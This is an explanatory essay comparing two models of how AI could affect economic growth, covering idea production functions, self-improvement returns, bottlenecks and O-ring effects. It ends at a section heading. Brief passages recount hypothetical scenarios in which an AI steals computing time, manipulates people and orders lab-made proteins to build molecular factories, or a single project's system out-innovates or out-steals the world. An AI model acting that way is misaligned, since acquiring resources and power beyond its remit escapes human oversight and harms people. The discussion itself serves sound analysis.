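# Two models of economic growth from AI: intelligence as the main driver, or as one input among many

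## The two models and the two meanings of intelligence

Some researchers expect the world economy to double within months if artificial intelligence (AI) comes to outdo people at every mental skill, including design, planning, persuasion and scientific reasoning. Others expect the economy to keep growing by a few percent a year, much as it has for decades. Even if the two groups agree about what AI can do, they differ on how much of economic growth comes from thinking and how much comes from tools, energy, materials, experiments and the institutions that organise all of these.

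The philosopher Magnus Vinding set out the two positions in *Two Contrasting Models of "Intelligence" and Future Growth*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 24 November 2022. Under Model 1, individual cognitive ability is by far the main driver of growth and the main limit on it, so machines that surpassed it would set off explosive growth. Under Model 2, cognitive ability is one important input among many, so surpassing it would change growth rates only gradually. Neither model is about whether AI is dangerous, and Vinding stresses that a person can hold Model 2 and still think that avoiding an AI catastrophe should come first.

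In *Predicting Long-Term Technological Change*, Fisher and Severini (2025) reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They argue that people who disagree about whether human-level AI will transform society disagree mostly about the history and future of technological change, and much less about the technology itself. They regard the dispute as philosophical and subjective. Vinding is more hopeful that evidence can change people's views, and he spends most of his essay trying to do that.

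### Growth rates, doubling times and bottlenecks

An economy's output is the value of what it produces in a year. Its growth rate is the percentage by which output rises each year, and its doubling time is how long output takes to double at that rate. At 3 percent a year, roughly the pace of the world economy in the 2010s, output doubles in about 23 years. At 30 percent, it doubles in under three years and, because growth compounds, increases more than 400-fold in 23 years.

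The usual threshold for "explosive growth" is 30 percent a year. It comes from *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, a report by Tom Davidson for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Davidson puts growth in output per person in the leading economies at about 2 percent a year since 1900. Model 1 in its strong form implies much faster growth than 30 percent. An economy that doubles every two months grows by 6,300 percent a year, and Vinding points out that 30 percent is far closer to today's rate than to that. An argument for 30 percent growth may therefore give little support to a claim of 6,300 percent.

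Output can rise because people work more hours, or because firms install more machines and buildings, which economists call capital. It can also rise through better methods, new products or better organisation, with no increase in labour or capital. Total factor productivity measures the part of output growth that more labour and capital do not explain. To estimate it, economists weight the growth of each input by the share of national income it earns, then subtract the total from output growth. If output grows by 3 percent, labour by 1 percent and capital by 4 percent, and labour earns two thirds of national income and capital one third, the inputs account for 2 percentage points of growth (two thirds of 1, plus one third of 4). Total factor productivity accounts for the remaining 1. Cleverer people, better instruments and better-run firms can all raise total factor productivity, and the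 figure does not show which of them did, so supporters of either model can cite a rise as evidence.

A bottleneck is an input whose scarcity limits output however plentiful the other inputs become. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding argues that if a million times as many agents suddenly set to work on better software, hardware production and energy would soon hold them up. He says they would then be back to advancing the whole economy, a task nearly all people and machines are already engaged in.

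### Cognitive ability and goal-achieving ability

Much of the dispute comes from the word "intelligence", which people use in two different senses. The first is cognitive ability, or what an individual mind can do. Vinding calls this "Intelligence 1" and regards it as the everyday meaning of the word. IQ tests are designed to measure it, and psychologists often connect it with the g factor, the statistical tendency of people who do well on one kind of mental test to do well on others. The second sense, which Vinding calls "Intelligence 2", is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals by any means, including tools and organisations.

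Vinding adapted the broader notion from Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Legg and Hutter wanted a definition that would fit people, animals and machines, so they looked for what ten definitions by psychologists had in common. All ten describe an individual who acts within an environment and succeeds or fails by some standard. Most also stress learning, which implies that the environment holds surprises. Legg and Hutter arrived at the definition "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They compared it with a statement by 52 experts that listed reasoning, planning, problem solving and quick learning. They did not dispute the list, but they took intelligence to be the effect of such capacities rather than the capacities themselves. A machine might produce the same effect through capacities that no human has.

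Legg and Hutter defined intelligence for a single agent that sends out actions and receives perceptions, whereas Vinding applies their idea to a civilisation together with its factories, ships and laboratories. In Legg and Hutter's definition, everything outside the agent belongs to the environment, which would include any tools within its reach. Their formal measure combines the agent's performance across a huge range of environments, so access to one well-stocked workshop adds little to the score. A later review, *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), classes their definition as one that treats intelligence as a relationship between agent and environment. This helps show the difficulty with Vinding's use of it, because an agent's ability to achieve goals depends heavily on what one counts as part of the agent.

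Cognitive abilities help people achieve goals, so they are part of goal-achieving ability, and Vinding expects adherents of both models to accept this. But goal-achieving ability includes more than cognitive abilities. His examples are constructing a large building and sending a spaceship to the moon. Both require a great deal of thought, but also cranes or rocket engines, refined materials, fuel, and many people who each know a different part of the job. If the engineers of the first moon landing were moved to the year 1500, they would keep all their cognitive skills but would not get to the moon.

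These examples show that the two abilities are different, but not how quickly a vastly better mind could turn one into the other. Somebody had to think of each of those tools, so a believer in Model 1 can reply that a good enough mind would quickly work out how to rebuild them.

### Vinding's three scales and his network of tools

Vinding presents the models as simplified positions at opposite ends of a spectrum, and he places them by their answers to three questions.

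| Question | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| How large a part of goal-achieving ability is cognitive ability? | Very large | Rather modest |
| How far does human cognitive ability limit growth? | It is by far the main bottleneck | It is a significant bottleneck among many others |
| How suddenly will machines surpass the human abilities that matter most for growth? | Quite suddenly, perhaps in weeks or months | Gradually, over many decades or even centuries |

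He claims only that an answer near one end of a scale tends to push people toward the same end of the others, and the connection seems fairly loose. Someone could expect machines to surpass people at nearly all mental skills within a few years and still think energy and construction would hold growth near its present rate. Rapid progress in AI is strong evidence about how suddenly machines overtake people, but much weaker evidence about how far growth depends on thinking.

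To contrast the two models, Vinding sketches the world economy at five dates: 20,000 BC, 1500, 1950, 2020 and 2040. An adherent of Model 1 focuses on the share of human cognitive abilities that machines surpass. In 1500 that share is zero. By 1950 machines surpass people at a narrow range of tasks, such as calculating the decimals of pi, and by 2020 they match or nearly match people in many domains. On this view, machines surpass people at virtually everything around 2040, though Vinding does not insist on the year. AI systems then replace human minds as the limiting factor on progress, and because these systems keep improving themselves, the economy doubles in months or weeks.

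That share is hard to measure. When a reader of the essay asked whether anyone had tracked the percentage of tasks at which computers are superhuman, Vinding knew of no such measure and thought it would depend a lot on which tasks were included. Test scores are an unreliable substitute. Legg and Hutter describe a computer with only specialised routines for shape patterns, number sequences and verbal analogies, which might earn a respectable IQ score but be nearly useless at anything else.

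Adherents of Model 2 focus on how much external tools contribute to progress. Vinding pictures people and tools as nodes in one network. By 1500 the network already included scientific instruments and tools for farming and mining, and the existing tools largely determined which new ones people could make. In that sense, technology was slowly improving itself centuries before computers, across the whole collection of tools rather than within a single machine. By 1950 the network included combustion engines, telephones and early computers. Vinding suggests that removing the engines or the telecommunications would have made growth negative until people had reinvented and redeployed them. By 2020 machines did a large share of the design, calculation, transport and manufacturing behind each new generation of technology, though neither machines nor people did this work independently. Vinding allows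 that humans may still be the most important single node.

The thought experiment about engines shows that engines were necessary in 1950, as were people and food. It does not help forecast whether growth would explode if one input became vastly more abundant while the rest stayed the same, because it only considers removing an input. For Model 2 to be correct, the other inputs must also be hard to replace and slow to expand, even for very capable machines.

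Under Model 2, the bottlenecks in manufacturing and energy remain even when machines surpass humans in 80, 90 or even 100 percent of cognitive abilities, and they become more important as thinking becomes cheap. The forecast for 2040 is therefore continued progress along roughly the existing trend. Vinding leans firmly toward this model, partly because growth rates have been falling. He gives less than a 20 percent chance that self-improving AI will lead to an economy that doubles in under a year.

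### Who holds which view

Vinding names six people whose views mostly resemble Model 1:

- I. J. Good, the British statistician who wrote in 1965 about an "ultraintelligent machine"
- Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the mathematical theory of prediction
- Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who popularised the idea of a technological singularity
- Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk
- Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*
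- Anna Salamon, a co-author of work on the "intelligence explosion"

The people he places near Model 2 are the technologist Ramez Naam, the futurist Max More, the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis, the writer Tim Tyler, the economist Bryan Caplan and the AI researcher François Chollet. He offers the list as an impression and says neither model fits anyone perfectly.

Everyone in the first group expects an intelligence explosion, which is not quite the same as an economic explosion. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad describes the hypothesis as the claim that AI agents able to improve themselves will soon be many times more intelligent than an ordinary person. He thinks it rests on poorly supported assumptions about growth in intelligence. Even if the hypothesis is true, concluding that factories, power stations and output will also grow explosively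 requires the further premise that a lack of intelligence was holding them back. Model 1 includes that premise.

The economist Robin Hanson and the engineer Eric Drexler fit neither group. Both doubt that a single AI system will set off a growth explosion by improving itself. They expect AI capabilities to grow across a broad economy of many systems, which is close to Model 2. Yet both think it quite likely that AI will bring explosively fast growth. Hanson bases his view on past accelerations in growth.

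One reader defended a similar combination in a comment on the essay. He found it plausible that cognition is a modest part of goal-achieving ability and one bottleneck among many, that machines will overtake people step by step, and that growth will explode anyway. Vinding conceded that his three answers do not rule this out, but he thought they make it much less likely, since they leave no single bottleneck whose removal would release the rest. This seems to be the most important gap in the two-model picture, because many inputs may limit growth and all of them may still expand quickly if machines can produce more of each.

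Another reader objected to how Vinding had sorted people. The reader wrote that Yudkowsky explicitly uses "general intelligence" to mean the ability to achieve goals, and that he has defined it as "efficient cross-domain optimization", or skill at steering toward goals in many fields without wasting resources. If so, it seems unfair to cast him as someone who cares only about what goes on inside a mind.

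Another commenter doubted that Yudkowsky always uses "intelligence" to mean the ability to achieve goals. His central worry is a superintelligent algorithm that has at least a little influence on the world. If superintelligence meant a vast ability to achieve goals, an algorithm with so little influence would not be superintelligent. His recent scenarios also rely mostly on cognition, as when a machine manipulates someone into building a tiny-scale factory with existing technology. The commenter suggested that Yudkowsky does measure intelligence by goals achieved, but is so confident that great cognitive ability will bring great ability to achieve goals that he often sees no need to separate the two.

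Vinding replied that he had not claimed otherwise. In his view, the models differ over how close the two notions are. Adherents of Model 1 see them as almost equivalent, while adherents of Model 2 see cognitive ability as a fairly modest part of the whole, alongside a vast set of tools. This describes the disagreement better than treating it as a dispute over definitions, because however Yudkowsky defines intelligence, it remains a factual question how far superior thought alone would take a machine that starts with little control over anything physical.

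In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) make a similar distinction. They separate intelligence from power, the ability to change one's environment, and argue that power is what matters when judging the effects of AI. Humans have gained enormous power through knowledge and tools, with much the same brains as before. "Power" in this sense is close to Vinding's goal-achieving ability, and Narayanan and Kapoor end up near Model 2. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they call normal technologies despite the great changes they brought. The distinction does not establish their forecast, since a sufficiently intelligent machine might acquire power quickly, as in Yudkowsky's scenarios. Their case for a slow transition also rests on how technologies spread. In Narayanan's slides on the essay, the invention of a method comes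 first, then products that use it, and then people adopt those products and adapt to them. He sees a big gap between today's models and useful products.

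## Theory: how growth could become explosive

AI could make growth explosive in two ways. In the first, machines cleverer than people might design still cleverer machines, with growth in the rest of the economy following. In the second, machines no cleverer than an ordinary worker might become able to do every job, so that a firm could buy new workers much as it now buys lorries. Model 1 depends on the first route, but the second is compatible with most of Model 2, so someone can agree with Vinding about intelligence and still expect explosive growth.

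### Minds that design better minds

I. J. Good made the original argument in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make.

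The conclusion requires a further premise. A machine that outdoes its designers may produce a successor only slightly better than itself, which produces one better by even less, until the improvements become negligible. The philosopher David Chalmers called the premise the proportionality thesis: any increase in a system's intelligence produces an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treats this as a question about investment. An AI can use its thinking to make larger, faster or better-designed minds, and he asks how much extra thinking it gains in return, which he calls the return on cognitive reinvestment.

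Yudkowsky's example is the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in December 1942. Such a reaction grows if k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, is above 1, and dies away if k is below 1. In the Chicago pile k was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly because 0.6 percent of the neutrons emerged after a delay, and without them k would have been below 1. Had k reached 1.0006 without the delayed neutrons, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of the reaction therefore depended on how many new neutrons each round produced per neutron and how long a round took. Yudkowsky says he is not arguing by analogy, but the return from each round and the length of a round also matter in the mathematics of self-improving AI.

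He describes three possible outcomes. In an "intelligence fizzle", performance rises only with the logarithm of the effort invested. Suppose an AI invests a million units of thinking and gains 6 units (the base-ten logarithm of a million). If it then invests all 1,000,006 units, it gains 6.0000026, so reinvesting barely increases the gain. In an "intelligence combustion", returns are slightly above the break-even level, as they seem to have been for the world economy in recent decades, and AI raises growth gradually. In an "intelligence explosion", returns are far above that level and each round of reinvestment is short.

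Yudkowsky gives two arguments for expecting an explosion. The first is that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, which suggests that cognitive gains don't require exponentially more effort. The second is that people have never been able to reinvest the gains from farming, science or computing in bigger or faster brains, whereas an AI could. The evolutionary argument seems weak, since it relies on a few steps of natural selection rather than on engineering, and Yudkowsky himself calls his short version of it "incredibly oversimplified". The second argument is better because it gives a reason not to assume that AI will repeat human economic history. But the actual returns remain unknown, so Thorstad's complaint about poorly supported growth assumptions still applies.

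Explosive growth also requires better minds to produce more output. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI first rewrites its own software and buys or steals time on existing computers, so it doesn't have to wait for anyone to build a chip factory. By the time those gains run out, it can work out how proteins fold. It emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, some of which deliver within 72 hours, and uses the resulting proteins to build molecular factories and then much faster processors. This is the most concrete version of Model 1, with a few laboratory deliveries replacing an industrial base. The scenario depends on whether thinking alone can shorten the physical steps that much.

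### The idea production function

Economists have a standard equation for research that makes Yudkowsky's question easier to handle. Charles Jones introduced the version below in 1995. If A is the stock of ideas and R is research effort, then new ideas arrive at the rate

dA/dt = c × A^φ × R^λ

where c is a constant. This is the idea production function. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much a larger research effort helps. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas, while at lower values some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ (phi) measures how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. If φ is positive, past discoveries make new ones easier to find. If it is negative, researchers have already found the easy ideas and each new one takes more work.

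When φ is below 1, a fixed number of researchers adds to the stock of ideas at a falling percentage rate. Jones argued that progress had stayed steady because better technology allowed the population to grow exponentially, and the growing population kept ideas growing too.

AI could remove the need for more people. Suppose AI systems do all AI research, and let A stand for the efficiency of their software. If the number of computer chips stays the same, doubling A allows those chips to run twice as many AI researchers. Research effort is then proportional to A, and putting A in place of R gives

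dA/dt = c × A^(φ + λ)

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, c × A^(φ + λ − 1). If φ + λ exceeds 1, the growth rate rises as A rises, so growth accelerates. If the sum equals 1, the growth rate is constant. If the sum is less than 1, growth slows even though machines do all the research.

Small differences in the exponents have large effects on growth. When λ = 1, each doubling of A multiplies its growth rate by 2^φ. At φ = −2, the growth rate falls to a quarter, so each doubling takes four times as long as the last. At φ = 0.5, the growth rate rises by a factor of 1.41, so each doubling takes about 0.7 times as long as the last.

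| | φ = −2 | φ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 1 year | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 4 years | 8.5 months |
| Third doubling | 16 years | 6 months |
| Fourth doubling | 64 years | 4.2 months |
| Ten doublings in total | about 350,000 years | 3.3 years |

At φ = 0.5 the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into about 3.4 years. Mathematicians call the end point a singularity. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity. Researchers use such an equation to describe growth before some limit takes over, and capability could still rise enormously by then.

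Researchers usually use past data to find out which case applies. If research effort has grown steadily at n percent a year, the equation implies that A's growth rate settles at λ/(1 − φ) times n percent. That ratio, the return to research, is one third in the slow case above and 2 in the fast one. As long as φ is below 1, the ratio exceeds 1 exactly when φ + λ does, so researchers only need to check whether software quality has grown faster than the effort spent on improving it. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes this as the conventional method. The constraints in its title are one reason for caution. A million AI researchers working in parallel may achieve far less than a million times as much as one, which would correspond to a low λ.

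### What the simple equation leaves out

In this derivation, A measures efficiency, so a higher A means more AI researchers of the same quality, not more intelligent ones. Ord therefore calls the result an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion, and says that a model of an actual intelligence explosion is still missing. He suggests treating this model as a lower bound, since AI systems could also spend some of their effort on becoming more intelligent.

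Growth driven by intelligence would be hard to model because nobody agrees on how to measure intelligence. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen roughly linearly while their odds of beating a player of fixed strength have grown exponentially. A claim that machine intelligence is improving exponentially may therefore reflect the choice of scale as much as the improvement itself.

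*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can perform. Efficiency is how much research AI produces per unit of computing power on those tasks. With a fixed stock of chips, capability gains alone cannot sustain an explosion, because automating more tasks only spreads the same chips across more work. Vinding's picture of Model 1 tracks the share of human cognitive abilities that machines have surpassed. On the paper's analysis, that share could reach 100 percent and progress could still slow unless efficiency improved quickly enough.

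*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a more general condition for self-sustaining acceleration. It uses elasticities, which measure the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1 percent. The feedback from better algorithms to further progress passes through three links:

- how strongly more efficient algorithms raise AI capabilities
- how strongly more capable AI raises total research effort
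- how strongly more research effort speeds up progress

For growth to become explosive, the product of the three elasticities plus φ must exceed 1. The simple derivation sets the first two elasticities at 1 and calls the last one λ. If the first two are each 0.6 instead, with φ still at 0.5 and λ at 1, the total is 0.36 + 0.5, or 0.86, and growth slows in the case that previously led to a singularity in 3.4 years. Research effort might respond weakly to better AI if, for example, researchers also need more chips for their experiments.

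The equation also leaves out the time each round of improvement takes. It treats progress as continuous, but researchers must design, train and test each new system before it can help with the next. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time. If the generation time can never fall below some minimum, AI can complete only a finite number of rounds by any given date, so there is no singularity, however large the improvement in each round.

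In Ray Solomonoff's 1985 model of a singularity, each doubling of computing speed also doubles the speed of the AI researchers who work on faster computers, which halves the time to the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year and the one after that six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years. For that to happen, human or artificial engineers would eventually have to design, build and install a new generation of chips in less than a second.

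Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. He estimates that it takes decades to replace the lithography machines that print chips, and months to design better training for a model. AI can improve the software tools around a model in seconds, but he expects those gains to run out soon if nothing else changes. He finds it plausible that progress will speed up from a human pace to a much faster machine pace, continue exponentially for a while and then level off. That could still be dangerous, since a tenfold speedup would fit a decade's worth of progress into each year.

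Ord also warns that nobody can tell from measurements over a limited period whether such a process will explode. An elasticity above 1 today is evidence for an explosion, but it could fall later, and the measurements are too rough to settle cases near the borderline. His emphasis on generation time is probably more important for the dispute between the two models. Lithography machines and laboratories, which are among the bottlenecks in Model 2, help determine how long each round takes, even if AI does all the thinking.

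### Machines that do all the work

Even a successful software explosion would only produce better software. The route through machine labour starts with the production of ordinary goods. At present, an economy that doubles its machines and buildings without adding workers gets much less than double the output, because the new machines lack people to run them. If capital earns a third of national income, the standard calculation gives an increase of about 26 percent. Labour is scarcer than capital because investment can double the number of factories within a few years but cannot double the workforce.

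Now suppose machines can do every task that workers do, including building and repairing machines. More capital then means more workers as well, and doubling the capital doubles output:

Y = A × K

Here Y is output, K is capital (including the machines that act as workers) and A is what each unit of capital produces in a year. Better ideas raise A, which is why economists reuse the letter. If people invest a share s of output, and a share d of capital wears out each year, capital and output both grow at the rate s × A − d.

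Full automation makes growth self-sustaining, but whether growth is explosive depends on how much capital produces each year relative to its value. Suppose people save a quarter of output and 5 percent of capital wears out each year. If capital produces a third of its value annually, growth is 3.3 percent, much like today's. If it produces its full value, growth is 20 percent. Growth reaches 30 percent, the usual threshold for explosive growth, if capital produces 1.4 times its value each year.

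Growth then accelerates if A keeps rising. In the combined case, a larger economy pays for more machine researchers, who raise A, which makes the economy grow faster. This happens even when φ = −2, which stopped the software loop almost at once, because research effort now grows with the whole economy instead of with software efficiency alone. The route through machine labour is therefore more robust to diminishing returns in research. But it assumes that machines can reproduce every input, and one essential input in fixed supply could eventually hold back growth.

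The economists Trammell and Korinek, who review the economic effects of AI that could do essentially all work, reach a similar ranking. They find that fully automating production would dramatically raise the growth rate even without automated research. Automating research would speed up the transformation, but might not cause it alone. This is a difficulty for Model 1, because its supporters emphasise automated research, the less dependable of the two steps.

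The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones explored explosive variants of this kind in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). In some, the growth rate rises exponentially without limit, as in Y = A × K when A grows by a steady percentage. In others, output becomes infinite in finite time. The economists do not claim that any variant is plausible. They say there are reasons to think that their equations for an intelligence explosion are the wrong ones, chiefly bottlenecks that AI cannot resolve. Vinding regards Model 2 as an intuitive version of those reasons.

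The route through machine labour may also need less advanced AI. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes feedback loops that could greatly accelerate change without superintelligence, over five to 20 years rather than a few months. It argues that the case for acceleration is more robust than most people realise. Even without superintelligence, the argument requires AI with very broad competence, because a machine that can replace any worker must be able to fix a boiler, run a clinic and negotiate with suppliers.

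### Hanson's objection, and his own explosion

Robin Hanson expects explosive economic growth, but thinks it very unlikely to come from what he calls a local explosion, in which a small team with a tiny share of the world's resources finds a powerful innovation in AI design. The team's system would use that innovation to find others, and within days to months it would be better at innovation, or at theft, than the rest of the world combined. Hanson compares this scenario to the plot of a comic book about a super-villain, in a passage reproduced in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016).

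Hanson mainly asks how one project could out-innovate everyone else, who are also trying to innovate and have far more resources. Better software makes it easier to write better software, but this helps people outside the project too. A project that keeps its discoveries secret stops others from building on them, but it also gives up the income from selling them. To Hanson, "intelligence" is just a name for being good at many mental tasks, each of which draws on many separate skills, so there is no single place to improve it. He compares the idea of one project taking over to someone in the year 1000 who hears that industry is coming and involves iron and coal, and who might then picture a blacksmith forging an industry by himself and using it to make everyone bow to him.

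Hanson makes fifteen short arguments in the passage that Muehlhauser reproduces. Among other things, he says that the high-level design of AI systems had made only a modest difference to their performance in 60 years of research, that improvements in algorithms seem to follow improvements in hardware, and that a few geniuses do not produce most research progress. He also reads the evolutionary record differently from Yudkowsky. He thinks human and primate brains differ only modestly, and that humans got ahead mainly by sharing culture, which even a small difference in brains could have made possible. If he is right, the rise of humans is better evidence about the effects of accumulated knowledge than about the returns to better brains.

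One reader complained that the works Hanson cites support his claims much less than his confident wording suggests, and Muehlhauser agreed. The general argument about one project against the world is stronger than several of the fifteen points. But it is more about who would control an explosion than whether one will happen, since growth could accelerate everywhere at once if every company's AI systems improved each other's.

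In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (1998), Hanson considers "ems", software copies of scanned human brains. A firm that wants more skilled workers buys more computers and runs more copies. Capital therefore turns freely into labour, as in Y = A × K, and Hanson concludes that the world economy would double in months. As Yudkowsky points out, the model contains no agent smarter than any existing human, so the explosive growth comes entirely from the supply of workers.

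The engineer and writer J. Storrs Hall, replying to Muehlhauser's post, suggested another feedback loop, which doesn't require a self-improving machine. Once AI visibly works, it attracts money and talent, which speed up results, and those results attract more money. He cited aviation as a precedent. It had almost no funding before 1910 but had scheduled international flights by the end of the 1920s. This loop explains why a field might grow quickly for some decades, but it can only keep drawing in money and people until it has a large share of those available in the economy.

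### Many bottlenecks and an explosion anyway

In a long debate with Vinding, the reader of his essay who accepted most of Model 2 but still expected an explosion described a feedback loop in which more output supports more people or AI, they produce more ideas, and those ideas raise output further. The loop doesn't depend on removing a single master bottleneck, because every input grows as the economy becomes able to afford more of it.

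Vinding replied that this was by far the most plausible account of how growth could explode, but that it would need an explosion in hardware. More AI researchers need more chips, and progress in hardware has been slowing as transistors approach their physical limits. Explosive growth would most likely need an explosion in energy production as well. Vinding could not see how better software would cause one, since someone would still have to build the power stations.

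The reader answered that he expected an explosion in the amount of hardware, with far more mines and chip factories, along with more efficient software. Limits on how good each chip can be would then matter much less. Vinding thought this weakened the argument further, because efficiency gains have been an important source of past growth, and without them each further expansion costs more than people are used to. For example, he argued that if the number of robots kept growing by about 12 percent a year, as it was then doing, and innovation per head kept falling, an economy of robots would still grow by no more than 12 percent a year.

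The reader compared this to predicting the spread of fusion power from the number of fusion plants today. A technology that is improving quickly but still lags behind its rival has few buyers, and demand jumps once it overtakes the rival. People take about 20 years to train and work about eight hours a day, and investors can't manufacture more of them for a return. A machine that matched people's abilities would have none of these limits. He agreed that making more of these machines wouldn't be enough for explosive growth, which would also need a growing stream of new ideas.

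Vinding answered that machines overtake people one task at a time. They have long done so in harvesting, calculation and manufacturing, yet growth in the world economy has slowed in recent decades. He saw no reason why the remaining tasks should be different.

One possible reason is that as long as a few essential tasks need people, labour stays scarce and extra machines bring diminishing returns. The equation Y = A × K applies only when no such task is left. Both sides should therefore expect slow growth during partial automation, and that slow growth is weak evidence about what would follow full automation. But Vinding may be right that the last tasks will be automated slowly, in which case growth would rise over decades without a sudden jump.

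The argument about hardware and energy seems to be the crux. Chip factories and power stations are capital too, and machines that can do any job can build them. Whether growth becomes explosive then depends on how long the building takes and whether land, minerals or permission to build would run short. Vinding's evidence on the limits of transistors concerns how good one chip can become, so it is weaker against someone who expects many more chips of today's quality. His point about rising costs is harder to dismiss, and the reader did not really answer it.

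Another commenter proposed a different limit. If people still decide what the machines should make, their ability to work out what they want could become the bottleneck. The reader doubted this and asked whether no one in this scenario would want to make a lot of money. The commenter replied that making money means selling things people want, and that people can consider only so many new products at a time.

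Whether cognition is the main limit on growth is therefore a separate question from whether growth will explode, and evidence on the first doesn't settle the second. Hanson thinks cognition is not the main limit but that growth will probably explode. The opposite combination is also coherent. If thinking were the main limit but φ were −2, each advance would make the next so much harder that even vastly better minds would bring only slow progress.

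### Linked sectors, and how fast "explosive" is

The two routes also reinforce each other. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026) models an economy with several research sectors. In this model, automating research sets off a technological feedback loop, in which discoveries in each sector help the others, and an economic one, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas.

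A simplified example shows why the links matter. Suppose software and chip research each have λ = 1 and φ = −0.5. Alone, each sector has φ + λ = 0.5 and slows down. But twice as many AI researchers can run when either software or chips become twice as good, and four times as many when both do. If the two improve together, research effort grows with the square of A, and the sum becomes −0.5 + 2, or 1.5. Two loops that would each have fizzled now accelerate together. (The example assumes that better chips replace the old ones at once, which is generous.)

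In a simple simulation that Davidson and colleagues calibrated to trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and just 5 percent of research elsewhere produces a singularity within six years. They report that the result holds despite bottlenecks if tasks are automated quickly enough. A supporter of Model 2 would question whether software research can be fully automated and whether automation elsewhere would be fast enough. Ord's argument about generation times also suggests that real growth would stop accelerating well before the singularity. The simulation suggests that, once software research is fully automated, modest automation elsewhere could be enough to make growth explosive, but its six-year figure should not be taken as a forecast.

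Davidson was more cautious in his 2021 report. He put the chance of explosive growth before 2100 at more than 10 percent. He thought it at least as likely that growth would slow until the world economy doubled only about every 50 years, or grew about 1.4 percent a year. He gave this slowdown a probability of at least 25 percent, with an unstable central estimate of about 40 percent.

His threshold of 30 percent a year is still much slower than the growth predicted by strong versions of Model 1, in which the economy doubles within weeks. Raising growth from 3 percent to 30 percent a year shortens the doubling time by a factor of nine. Shortening it from there to a month would take a further factor of about 32, and shortening it to a week would take a factor of about 138.

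The equation Y = A × K shows roughly how productive machines would have to be to reach those speeds. If a quarter of output is saved and reinvested continuously, machines must produce output worth their full cost in about 11 days for the economy to double every month, and in two and a half days for it to double every week. Even if all output went into new machines, weekly doubling would require them to do this in about ten days. An economy made of steelworks, chip factories and power stations could not reproduce itself nearly that fast. Machine labour using familiar technology might conceivably bring growth of 30 percent a year, but doubling within weeks would take something like Yudkowsky's molecular factories, and inventing those would probably take far better minds.

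## Theory: how essential inputs hold growth back

Even if machines do nearly all the work, the few essential tasks left to people can set the pace of growth. Economists call tasks weak links when all of them are essential, so the scarcest ones limit total output. Coey (2026) argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that economists expect much less from AI than people in the industry do, largely because economists see weak links as a serious constraint. Weak links resemble Vinding's bottlenecks, but economists have put the idea into equations, so they can calculate how much a few slow tasks would matter.

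### Cost disease and O-rings

In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that industries whose productivity grows quickly, such as farming and manufacturing, often shrink as a share of the economy, while industries that improve slowly take up a growing share. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Televisions and food have become cheaper relative to health care and education, which still depend on people's time.

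*Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, published in The Gradient, gives the example of an economy that produces only essays and buildings. If AI makes writing 100 times faster but doesn't speed up construction, the economy may only double in size, because essays are a poor substitute for buildings.

A simple example gives almost exactly that result. Suppose writing and building each take half of all working hours, and people always want the two in the same proportion. An essay and a building each take one unit of work, so a pair takes two. Once writing is 100 times faster, a pair takes 1.01 units, and the same workforce produces 1.98 times as many pairs. Construction now takes up 99 percent of working hours, so making writing another 100 times faster would raise output by only 1 percent. Even the first gain depends on writers becoming builders, because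 otherwise there would be no extra buildings and the number of pairs would not rise.

Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" model is about quality rather than quantity. As Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) recounts, it is named after the rubber seals that became brittle in record cold and leaked, destroying the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In the model, a product's value depends on the qualities of all its tasks multiplied together. If a product takes 20 tasks and workers get each one right 95 percent of the time, all 20 go right only 36 percent of the time.

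Charles Jones (2026), in his slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of a chain of 20 tasks. Perfecting 17 of them would raise the success rate to 86 percent, where it would stay until someone improved the other three. If one of those three succeeded only half the time, the rate would reach only 45 percent.

The multiplication also makes fixing a weak task more valuable as the other tasks improve. Raising one task from 50 to 100 percent reliability adds 19 percentage points to the overall success rate when the other 19 tasks each work 95 percent of the time, but 50 points when they always work. Partial automation therefore gives firms a stronger reason to automate the rest, which lends some support to the view that bottlenecks will disappear quickly.

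### Tasks, machines and a σ below 1

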